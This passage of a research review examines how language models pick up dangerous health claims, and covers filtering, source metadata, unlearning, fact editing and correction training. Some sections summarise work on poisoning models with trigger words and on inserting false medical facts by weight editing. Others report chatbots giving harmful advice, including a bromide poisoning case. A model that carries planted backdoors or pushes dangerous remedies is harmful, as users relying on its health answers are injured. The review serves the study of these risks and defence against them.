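Li and colleagues studied only toxicity, which is largely a matter of tone, and a politely worded false claim has no such tone to suppress. Sales copy for miracle cures has a recognisable style, and a model with a clear internal concept of that style might be easier to steer away from it, but nobody seems to have tested this. The share of toxic text in their training data was also very high, so a developer who applied the result directly would have to add an enormous number of remedy pages.

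Another option is to keep the information but change how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) first scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model then rewrote the mildly unsafe pages to add context about their risks. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into articles with a moral lesson.

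The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text, gave them ordinary safety training, and then trained them a little more on harmless math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The models trained on the raw pages then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Keeping only the safest pages raised this to 43.8%, while adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%. Adding the refusals brought it down to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons brought it down to 20.0%.

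Labelling brought the biggest further gain, lowering the rate to about 8%. The researchers scattered a special marker through unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict it near harmful text. As the finished model wrote an answer, software discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak evidence against filtering in general, because keeping only the safest pages also narrowed the range of the model's training text. O'Brien and colleagues later tested models from the same project and found that filtered models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. This fits their view that filtering does little to change general tendencies.

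Rewriting could suit remedies and challenges well. Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to make every sentence safe when read alone. If the article about the penny challenge had followed that rule, Alexa could not have read out the stunt without its warning. A rewritten page about greta could likewise mention that it contains lead in the same sentence that says it is used for stomach upset.

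The rewriting model would first have to detect that the page is wrong. A small model may not have learned what brindleroot does to the liver, and would then only tidy the seller's claims. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary rewriting preserved about two thirds of the claims they had planted. A politely worded remedy page might not be rewritten at all, since a model scoring it for safety could easily rate it as harmless.

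### Whether filtered models can learn to refuse

If models need to have seen harmful text to handle it, models trained without medical text should be bad at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training each of their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then trying it on new examples of both.

The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The other two filtering methods did worse. The model that processed medical tokens but was not trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The results support using placeholders, but not filtering in general.

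Rathi and Radford think their result is compatible with the work on toxicity. A model trained without medical words can recognise a medical question just from its unfamiliar words. Toxic writing mostly uses words that also appear in other training text, so to recognise it a model needs some examples of people using those words as insults. Bad health advice is more like toxic writing, because people selling remedies and doctors share most of their vocabulary.

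A further test supports this explanation. Models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. That would be a serious weakness in a chatbot that people ask about remedies. It could learn to refuse every health question, but it would have trouble treating black salve differently from chamomile tea, so a cancer patient who asked about the salve would get the same refusal as someone with a mild cold.

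## Whether knowing a text's source helps

Instead of filtering pages out, a developer could keep them along with their provenance, a record of where they came from. A model trained with these records might learn to rely more on poison centres than on online shops. Investigators could also use the records to trace a bad answer to the pages behind it. One use could work even if the other failed. For example, a model could learn to favour hospitals without anyone knowing which page taught it that a tea cures infections.

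### Web addresses in training text

Crawlers record each page's address, but ordinary pretraining shows the model only the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address in front of each page for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

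Addresses therefore help a model learn faster, but they may not teach it to tell good sources from bad. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model did just as well, so it probably needed to know only which pages came from the same site. One of the ten tests asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Addresses raised the score on it from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more text reached 37.8%. Each model was also trained only once.

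The researchers also tried putting a web address in front of the question. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan. A chatbot's developer could try the same with a poison centre's address. However, made-up addresses also improved the scores, so a seller whose website sounds like a kidney research institute might benefit too.

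A web address seems to help more than a general quality rating. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with topic labels and scores for how educational each page looked, and found that only addresses sped up training. But source information can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that it made models worse at working out what a short prompt was about, though it helped with longer ones. This may matter for questions about remedies, since many are only a few words long.

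### Learning which sources are dependable

None of those experiments compared a reliable source with an unreliable one, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) did in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used a dataset of 4,000 famous people, mostly replacing the names with random aliases, and gave Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, two rounds of extra training.

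In the first round, the model was trained on definitions that said who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which served as a source label. Definitions with one label always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In the second round, the model was trained on new definitions with both labels but no questions, so nothing rewarded it for treating the labels differently. Its answers to later questions showed that it still learned more from the definitions with the reliable label. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

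This is the best evidence that a model can learn which sources to rely on, but two other results are less encouraging. When the labels were right 95% of the time instead of always, the model learned more from a false definition by the usually reliable source than from a true one by the usually unreliable source. That is a problem for health advice because usually reliable sources, such as news sites, publish some of the endorsements of disputed cures. In one test, the model learned more from a label it had never seen before than from the reliable one, a result the researchers couldn't explain. A newly opened shop that promotes a remedy might therefore be at no disadvantage compared with an established source.

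The experiment also gave the model correct answers to check each source against. On the web, a source looks dependable if other pages agree with it, so shops that copy each other's claims can look dependable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

Marking the useful text in training data can help a model retain more of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was about people whose details the model saw 100 times each. The rest was "junk" about 100 million other people, most of whom it saw once or not at all. Adding the junk cut the amount the model stored about the first group by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token, much like a website's name, in front of the useful text, the junk cut that amount by only a factor of 2.

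The model learned on its own which text was worth storing, but the text it treated as junk was just as true as the rest, only rarer. If the same thing happens with remedies, a model would treat a claim that a seller repeats on a hundred pages as worth storing and a poison centre's single notice as junk.

A developer could label false pages as false instead of relying on these clues. Slocum and colleagues tried this by putting a warning in front of each false document. Training on the documents still made the model more likely to accept the claims, and the warnings helped only with absurd ones. When asked about the unlabelled documents, the model rated many as obviously machine-written, yet it had learned from those too. A "sales page" label may therefore do little to stop a model from accepting a plausible claim about a herbal tea.

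### Sources named in the prompt

Researchers have also named sources in the prompt, as a retrieval system does. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading claims attributed to real news outlets. The correlation between the size of the change and independent ratings of the outlets was only 0.09. It was 0.46 with the models' own ratings, which suggests that the models often misjudged the outlets. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but no better at weighing its source.

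Models also tend to prefer information with any named source to information with none. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model tested did so when the two conflicted. A seller could exploit this by attributing a claim to an institute that sounds real.

Better source ratings would not fully solve the problem. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes fact-checking models that received a trust label with each piece of evidence, high for journals, governments and news agencies and low for tabloids and social media. The labels influenced the models' verdicts, so the researchers wrote a prompt reminding the models that a highly trusted source can be wrong. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points to a related weakness of overall ratings, that a source's credibility depends on the claim. For example, a newspaper with excellent election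 coverage can be careless about herbs.

Fakes that look like research are even harder to deal with, as the bixonimania preprints showed. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models several sources to combine, some of which contained impossible statistics. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Claude, gave the invented figures about as much weight as valid ones, as long as the text read like professional analysis. The models could detect the invented figures when examining them in isolation. Telling the models exactly which checks to make made them distrust valid sources too. Source labels help against such a fake only if whoever assigns them has already recognized that it is fake.

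### Finding the words of an answer

Suppose a model without web access generates the sentence "Brindleroot tea cures kidney infections by flushing bacteria out of the kidneys," and an investigator wants to know where the claim came from.

The simplest method is to search the training text for the same words. *What's In My Big Data?*, which Elazar and colleagues released in 2023, counts and searches text in several open corpora. Infini-gram, which Liu and colleagues released in 2024, keeps a sorted index of every position in a corpus, so it can find a phrase of any length among trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI added to its chatbot in 2025, applies infini-gram to whole answers. It highlights long, distinctive runs of words that also occur in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them.

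For the brindleroot answer, OLMoTrace might highlight "flushing bacteria out of the kidneys" and show three documents. One is the seller's page, and another is the poison centre's notice, which repeats the claim in order to reject it. The third is a hospital leaflet about drinking plenty of water, which doesn't mention the tea.

The search would show that the model's training data contained those words, but not that the model learned the claim from any of the three pages. The model might have combined the leaflet's phrase with what it had read about other herbal teas, in which case it would give the same answer without the seller's page. The OLMoTrace paper likewise cautions against treating a match as the cause of an answer. A search that finds nothing would not rule out the seller's page either, because models paraphrase.

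Search matches for a phrase can be mixed. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "vaccines cause autism" in part of a collection filtered for educational value, one of the top five results argued that Japanese data proved the claim, one flatly denied it, and three discussed court cases about it.

One of those three was an Associated Press report that the crawler had found on Infowars, a conspiracy site. The address identified the text's host but not its author. Conversely, a reputable forum can host copied sales text. Removing duplicates makes the problem worse, because the surviving copy may not be the original.

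### Estimating what changed the answer

An influence function addresses cause more directly. It estimates how much more or less likely an answer would become if a training document had counted slightly more:

influence = *a* · *H*⁻¹*d*

Here *a* lists how the log probability of the answer would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and *d* lists the same for the document. *H* describes how much each change would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data.

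In a toy model with two parameters, where *H* makes no difference and *a* is (2, 1), the seller's page has *d* = (3, −1). Its influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so it makes the answer more likely. The poison centre's notice has *d* = (−2, 1) and an influence of −3, so it makes the answer less likely. A word search would return both pages as matches.

The method can also find pages that share the answer's theme but not its wording. When Grosse and colleagues applied it in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, such passages were often the most influential ones in the larger models. For brindleroot, the top results might be articles about "cleansing" teas made from other plants.

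In 2024, Chang and colleagues compared an ordinary word search with their influence method, using a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. The word search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the model's answer. The researchers checked this effect by training the model a little further on each passage. The pages that state a model's answer are often not the ones that led the model to give it.

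But influence functions are estimates. They rely on approximations of *H*, which is too large to calculate exactly for a big model, and researchers usually screen the corpus first because checking every document would take too much computation. They also describe a small change to a finished model. If forty pages repeat a claim, each may have little influence, and removing any one may change nothing.

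The strongest evidence comes from training models on matched sets of text, as Tian and Rizoiu did with posts about bushfires. In one version, they kept the correct count of 24 people and changed only the wording, to misleadingly describe arrests. The models still said that people had been arrested for arson. A search for the famous false number would have missed these posts. Such experiments are practical with small models or short extra training, but hardly anyone could afford to pretrain a commercial model again to investigate one folk remedy.

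### Models that cite their training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters to cite the sources of its answers. They gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier and inserted it after every sentence. They then used examples from half of the documents to teach the model to give an identifier with its answers.

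The model correctly answered 88.8% of questions about the other half. When its answer was right, its first choice from 100,000 documents was also right 47.3% of the time, which is impressive but still means more than half of those citations were wrong. Inserting the identifiers also increased the training text by about 80%. Putting the identifier only at the start of each document, as Gao and colleagues did with web addresses, worked poorly for citation.

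Each fact appeared in only one document, so it had only one correct source to cite. A claim about a real remedy may appear on thousands of pages, and if a model cites one of them, the others may also have influenced its answer.

The table shows what each method could add to the brindleroot case.

| Method | Possible finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | The seller's page contains the same phrase | Whether the page affected the answer |
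| Citation by the model | The model names the seller's page | Whether the citation is correct |
| Influence function | The seller's page made the answer more likely | Whether the answer would survive without the page |
| Training again without the page | The model stops giving the answer | Whether other models learned the claim the same way |

### What developers disclose

All of these methods except citation by the model require access to the training text, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Outsiders can use them on Olmo 3, whose developers published both, but not on the leading commercial models, whose developers usually describe the training data only in broad categories such as public web pages, licensed material, user data and machine-written text.

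The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template, companies must list the main public datasets, the crawlers used and the period of collection. They must also list the top 10% of websites by the amount of text taken from them, though small companies can give a shorter list. California has required a general summary of training datasets since January 2026.

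The EU's list should cover most of the text, even though it would include only the top 10% of websites. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, the top 2% of websites supplied about 65% of the data, and the top 10% would supply more. The list would almost certainly leave out a shop with a few pages about brindleroot, and it might also leave out a small poison centre.

Even a complete list of websites would not show which pages remained after cleaning or what they said about a remedy. A developer could search its corpus for specific dangerous remedies and report how many pages endorse or reject each one, without publishing the corpus itself. Neither the EU nor California requires this.

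## Whether a learned practice can be removed after training

Suppose a developer finds the sellers' pages about brindleroot tea in its corpus and confirms that its finished chatbot produces answers praising the tea. The developer could delete the pages and train the model again from the start, but that would take weeks of computing to correct answers about one plant. *Unlearning*, which changes the trained model so that it no longer holds or uses particular knowledge, takes less computing.

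Much of the research on unlearning concerns private data, copyrighted books and dangerous science, where removing everything a model has learned about the subject is a good result. With a folk remedy, the developer first has to decide what to remove.

| Aim | Answer to someone who asks about the tea |
|---|---|
| Forget that the remedy exists | I don't know of a tea with that name. |
| Stop believing that it works | It doesn't cure kidney infections, and it can damage your liver. |
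| Stop recommending it | I can't recommend this tea. It may be harmful, and a kidney infection needs a doctor. |

If knowledge of the tea has been removed from a model, the model can't warn anyone about it. As with filtering before training, the model also has little information for checking the claims on a sales page it retrieves.

Slocum and colleagues judge how deeply a model believes a claim by whether it uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. A model could stop recommending brindleroot tea and still believe in it by these criteria. For example, it could warn someone who asks about the tea by name, as ordinary safety training teaches, but then include the tea in a meal plan for a person with kidney trouble.

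A dangerous challenge makes no claim that a model could learn to disbelieve, so a developer might want the model to forget how people perform the stunt but remember its name and the injuries it causes.

### Ways to change a trained model

One family of methods trains the model against chosen answers. Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, give the objective of a common version, gradient difference:

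objective = −*L*(*D*_f, *w*) + *L*(*D*_r, *w*)

Here *w* is the model's parameters. *D*_f is the forget set, the text the developer wants the model to lose, and *D*_r is the retain set, text it should still handle well. *L* is the model's prediction error on a set of text, the same −log *p* measure that pretraining reduces. Training minimizes the whole objective, so the minus sign on the forget-set term makes the model worse at predicting that text, while the other term keeps it good at predicting the retain set.

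Another problem with the minus sign is that the error it rewards has no upper limit. If the model gives "cures" a probability of 0.5 after "brindleroot tea", its error on that word is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the error is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. Training can therefore keep lowering the objective by making one word less and less likely, which may damage other knowledge that depends on the same parameters. A variant called KL minimization is meant to prevent this by penalizing the model when its answers on the retain set differ from the original model's.

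The formula also doesn't specify what the model should say instead of "cures". If the developer puts the sellers' pages in the forget set and the poison centre's notice in the retain set, training pushes the model towards rejecting the sellers' claim. Without the notice, training may just push the model towards some other claim.

Another family of methods disrupts the model's internal representations of a topic. Each layer of a model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers. Representation misdirection, or RMU, trains the model so that text from the forget set produces random-looking numbers at a chosen layer, while other text produces the same numbers as before. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used RMU and two other methods because earlier studies had found that they balanced forgetting with general performance. RMU suits a developer who wants the model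 to lose a whole subject. It is riskier for a single remedy, because a sales page and a warning about the same tea probably produce similar numbers, so the model could lose the warning too.

A developer can also edit a single association, such as the link between a drug and the illness it treats, by calculating a small change to one part of the network.

The most expensive approach is to make one model unlearn the topic and then train a new model on its outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the old one's parameters, so knowledge that remains in the old model but never appears in its outputs mostly shouldn't transfer. Rathi and Radford cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues in which a model trained this way could match one trained only on harmless data. A developer is unlikely to do this for one tea, but might for a long list of remedies. The old model's outputs would have to include good warnings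 for the new model to learn them.

### Editing single facts

In the best-known experiment on editing medical facts in a model, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false ones. As they report in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, they changed about 1.1% of the model's weights, the numbers that make up most of its parameters. They relied on earlier findings that certain layers work somewhat like a lookup table, in which a drug's name retrieves what the model has learned about the drug, and their method rewrites one entry in that table.

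The researchers tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. After an edit, the model became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when they reworded the sentence. The change also spread to related answers. An edit to GPT-J, an older open model, linked nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, to high blood sugar, and the model then described it as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. After another edit stated that aspirin treats cancer, words such as "gene" and "chemotherapy" became more common in the model's writing. The model's general ability to predict text did not change, so a standard test would not have revealed the edits.

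This is encouraging for corrections because the same operation could replace a false association with a true one without changing the rest of the model. But when Han and colleagues edited the small version of Llama 3 with false statements matched to questions from the American medical licensing exam, the model changed its answer to only 36.0% of the questions.

Later studies used harder tests and found the edits shallow. Slocum and colleagues used a newer editing method on Llama 3.3 70B and gave the model tasks in which the new fact mattered only indirectly. The edits often changed one aspect of a fact without changing what followed from it, and more edits per fact did not help. The facts were detailed stories, which are hard to break into single associations, so editing might work better for a simple correction. Han and colleagues, by contrast, judged spread mainly by how closely the model's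 text resembled the false statement, and a model can pass that test without reasoning from the statement.

After an edit, a model might say that azarcon powder contains lead, but a parent also needs it to suggest a blood test for the child and ask whether a sibling took the powder too. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested several editing methods on medical knowledge and found that inserting a short answer often produced a superficial change that generalized poorly. Inserting an explanation that the model had written worked better. An edit about black salve should therefore probably include the reason it is dangerous.

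### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressing an answer, so that the model no longer gives it under ordinary conditions, from weakening the model's underlying knowledge. It classes most methods that train against chosen answers as suppression. An earlier survey, *SoK* (2025), likewise concludes that such training mostly teaches the model to treat the unwanted text as a signal to behave differently.

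*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that after three unlearning methods had stopped models from giving an answer, the models' internal representations still held it, and it could soon re-emerge. A different paper with the same title, published in 2025, found that models could often infer an erased fact from related facts that remained, even when they held those facts with low confidence. A model that has lost the claim about brindleroot could likewise reconstruct it from what it has read about other "cleansing" teas. Filtering the training data is harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models resisted deliberate retraining on medical text about ten times as well as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

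How much it matters that knowledge is hidden rather than removed depends on who might want it back. A determined person may try to recover weapons research, so merely hiding it is a serious failure. A parent who asks about an orange powder isn't trying to defeat the model's training. *SoK* argues that suppression may be enough in many deployments, which seems right for a folk remedy on a company's own chatbot. Suppression is less reliable in open models, because a clinic could download one, train it further on its own leaflets, and bring back a suppressed claim without noticing.

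The larger worry is that making a model forget a remedy may also make it lose other things it learned. Davoudi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 8,820 patient notes and many questions about them, then tried to make it forget some of the patients. They scored how well it forgot those patients and how useful it remained on the rest, each from 0 to 1.

When the researchers chose the patients to be forgotten at random, RMU kept usefulness above 0.9 on factual questions but scored below 0.15 for forgetting. KL minimization scored above 0.9 for forgetting but close to zero for usefulness, because the model had started repeating itself. Gradient difference balanced the two, but it also collapsed when the researchers tried to remove 20% of the patients. The models also tended to forget the particular questions used in training more than the patients' notes, so a different question could still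 draw on the same information.

The pattern changed when the patients to be forgotten all had the same disease. RMU's forgetting score for cancer patients rose from below 0.2 to about 0.6 as the share of all patients to be forgotten grew from 5% to 25%. Gradient difference and KL minimization worked well for forgetting, but usefulness on the remaining patients was only about 0.4 to 0.7. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that removing some patients weakens a model's knowledge of others with the same condition.

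The test used patients' histories rather than claims about remedies, and the model had learned those histories in extra training just beforehand. Still, brindleroot is promoted for kidney infections, which antibiotics treat, and it is described in the same way as dozens of harmless teas. An attempt to erase the claim about brindleroot could make the model worse at explaining how doctors treat kidney infections, which someone who has been drinking the tea most needs to know.

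### Trying to remove rumours and poisoned data

None of these studies tested removing a folk remedy or a dangerous challenge. In the closest test of removing misinformation, *OFFSIDE* (2025) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models, which read both images and text, on facts and transfer rumours about 80 football players, then applied five unlearning methods to remove the rumours.

In the larger model, training purely against the rumours roughly halved their score for factual agreement, from 9.86 to 4.97, but the score for facts the model should have kept fell almost as far, from 9.83 to 5.34. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unlearning was general damage to the model's memory. KL minimization looked far better, cutting the rumour score to 0.57 while the score for the other facts fell only to 9.20. Yet on a classification task, the model still gave the answers it should have forgotten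 65.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. It had stopped writing the rumours but could apparently still recognize them, which an audit using only open questions would have missed.

The researchers then trained the models on corrected versions of the rumours and found that the unlearned rumours could easily return. Teaching a model the truth after erasing a false claim may therefore undo some of the erasure, perhaps because the correction mentions the same player and club. That would be bad for privacy, but it matters less for a folk remedy, as long as the model also recalls why the claim is wrong.

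Removing deliberately planted data has been no easier. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight removal methods under generous conditions, giving them every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, had learned from poisoned film reviews to misjudge any review that contained a trigger word. None of the methods fully removed every kind of poison across the language and image models tested. Most had looked successful on a standard check, which tests whether someone can tell that an example was in the training data.

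Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary ones do, and in a direction that clean data barely affects. They tested this only in simple statistical models. If it also holds for language models, training a chatbot on more accurate text about kidneys would do little to undo the claim about brindleroot unless that text addressed the claim itself.

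In *MUBox* (2025), which tested image classifiers, success at removing the effects of poisoning also varied greatly with the type of poisoning. Like Pawelczyk and colleagues, *MUBox* assumed that the developer had found all the bad data. A developer is unlikely to find every sales page that avoids a product's usual name. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data. Even retraining from scratch without 80% of them did not remove the harm, because the new model learned the same thing from the rest.

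One method in that study did remove a particular kind of trigger when the researchers had identified only a tenth of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But a trigger is an unusual pattern that a method can isolate, and a sales claim written in ordinary medical words may have no pattern that distinctive.

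### Training on corrections

Training on corrections adds knowledge rather than removing it. The developer writes or generates many documents stating that brindleroot tea doesn't treat kidney infections and can damage the liver, then trains the finished model on them. This is meant to make the model disbelieve that the tea works, and it leaves the model able to warn people about the danger.

The best evidence that a learned practice could be removed comes from Slocum and colleagues, although they mostly taught models false facts. For each fact, they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters. Models trained on these documents used the facts in new tasks, while models whose weights were edited directly mostly failed to. Training in English also changed the models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. That would help with remedies such as greta,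 since the families who use it may not ask in English.

The variety of the training texts mattered. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text could answer direct questions about a fact but were much worse at using it elsewhere. A developer who trains on a thousand reworded copies of the poison centre's notice may therefore get a model that recites the warning when asked but fails to apply it when writing a meal plan. Better material would include a doctor's account of a damaged liver, a pharmacist's advice and a page on treating kidney infections that mentions the tea in passing.

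True corrections should be easier to teach than most of these facts, because they agree with the rest of what the model knows. But models can absorb a plausible claim even from a document labelled as false, so a page that repeats a seller's pitch at length under the heading "Myth" might strengthen the model's belief in it. It is safer to state the danger first and keep the seller's claim short. Slocum and colleagues did find one framing that kept the model from believing a false claim, which was to tell it in training conversations to pretend the claim was true.

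A more awkward side effect is that the models began to mention the new facts unprompted. One model, trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought it up when asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. A chatbot with this habit might bring up black salve whenever someone asks about a mole, or a dangerous challenge whenever a child asks for a game. Adding ordinary web text to the training mix and putting a marker at the start of each document both reduced the problem, but neither removed it entirely. The marker taught the model to raise the subject mainly when it saw the marker.

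Corrections seem better for folk remedies, and unlearning is more useful for details that a warning can leave out, such as how to perform a stunt. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same remedy, so this conclusion rests on experiments with other kinds of facts.

### Keeping up with new fads

When a remedy or challenge appears after a model's training has ended, the model has nothing to unlearn. It may still pick up the sellers' claims from retrieved pages, and a correction can make it less likely to repeat them. Recent events were among the easiest facts for Slocum and colleagues to teach, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another. A developer could afford that for every new warning from a poison centre, but would also have to pay for the training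 and check that nothing else in the model had changed.

Many small corrections could interfere with each other. *MedREK* (2025) points out that real medical updates often affect several related facts, while editing methods for medicine mostly handle one fact at a time. A developer might have to correct dozens of remedies a year, and some will share an ingredient or be used for the same illness.

A faster option leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), the model first drafts an answer, and the system searches a list of unwanted knowledge for entries that match the draft. If the draft reveals something on the list, the model rewrites it, and otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged. The developer can cover a new remedy by adding an entry. The entry should contain the warning as well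 as the forbidden claim, or the rewritten answer may just omit the remedy without warning against it. The check protects only people who use the developer's system, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the list.

Developers have to repeat unlearning for each new generation of models, since each learns from a fresh crawl that may still contain the sellers' pages. They can add the correction documents directly to the next pretraining corpus, where the documents would also lower the support ratio for the sellers' claims.

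## Whether people who ask a model end up safer

People could end up worse off after asking a model that is right about every remedy if they misunderstand its answers or trust it instead of seeing a doctor. A flawed model could still help people who would otherwise have relied on something worse. The three views therefore also have to account for the net effect on people.

An injury to someone who followed a chatbot's advice would be the most direct evidence of harm. The best-known example is a poisoning that doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

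### The man who replaced his salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. In hospital he was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

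His blood test showed far too much chloride. The doctors consulted a poison centre and came to suspect bromide, which can register as chloride on the hospital's test. A more specific test found a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He improved over three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after going home.

As his mind cleared, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and had been surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He said he had read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors think the answer was probably about some other use, such as cleaning.

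The evidence that bromide made him ill is very strong, but the evidence about ChatGPT's part is weaker because it rests on his own account. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what he had asked, whether he had mentioned food, or whether ChatGPT had warned him. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0.

When Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters and did not recommend eating bromide, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Mentioning diet in the question might have made the answer better or worse.

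It is also unclear whether he would have poisoned himself without ChatGPT. His earlier reading had not given him a substitute for chloride, so ChatGPT may well have supplied the missing step. But he was willing to experiment on himself for three months and might have found the idea elsewhere. Doctors once widely prescribed bromide as a sedative, and *Bromide of Sodium*, an 1871 medical note now online, suggests that epilepsy patients use it in place of salt. There is no evidence that ChatGPT drew on this note, but the note shows that a dangerous substitution can appear in a respectable medical source, which a filter for sales pages would miss.

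OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which say its products are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The man may not have thought this applied to him, since he was changing his diet and did not think he was ill.

In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth reported putting the man's question to four chatbots. None made the bromide error, and Illingworth mainly criticized the answers for what they left out.

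This is encouraging but weak evidence of progress. Nobody knows the man's exact words, so the retest had to use a reconstruction. If each chatbot answered once, four good answers would still be compatible with a failure rate of about half. The case had also been in the news for more than a year, so the chatbots may have learned about this mistake from the coverage. It would be better to test them on other chemicals that people could confuse with food but that have never made headlines.

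### Other reported injuries

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT to explain his symptoms and put off getting treatment. His symptoms came from a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain, which can be a warning sign of a stroke. A folk remedy can do similar harm when people use it instead of effective care. But people often wait to see whether symptoms pass, so the patient might have delayed without a chatbot too.

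In January 2026 the San Francisco news site SFGate reported the overdose death of a 19-year-old Californian who had asked ChatGPT about drugs over many months. His mother had found the conversations, so there is better evidence of what the chatbot said than in the bromide case. The evidence that the chatbot caused the harm may be no stronger, though, because he was already interested in taking drugs.

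Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report a case of new psychosis in someone using a chatbot. They caution that it is unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones that have worsened. Either way, the suspected cause is the conversation itself rather than a remedy or a stunt.

These case reports, like those on challenges, can't show how common such harm is. The bromide patient mentioned ChatGPT only after his psychosis had eased, so other cases may well go unrecognised. Successes are even harder to see, because a mother who asks a model about an orange powder and then throws it away wouldn't appear in a case report.

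### An audit of 250 answers

Audits can at least measure how often chatbots give bad answers. For *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), Tiller, Marcon and colleagues tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five areas: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each area graded the answers. An answer was "problematic" if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm.

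The experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. Half of the questions were open-ended, and half were closed questions, which usually had one correct answer. The table is based on the counts in Ticong (2026), *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, and its middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
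|---|---|---|---|
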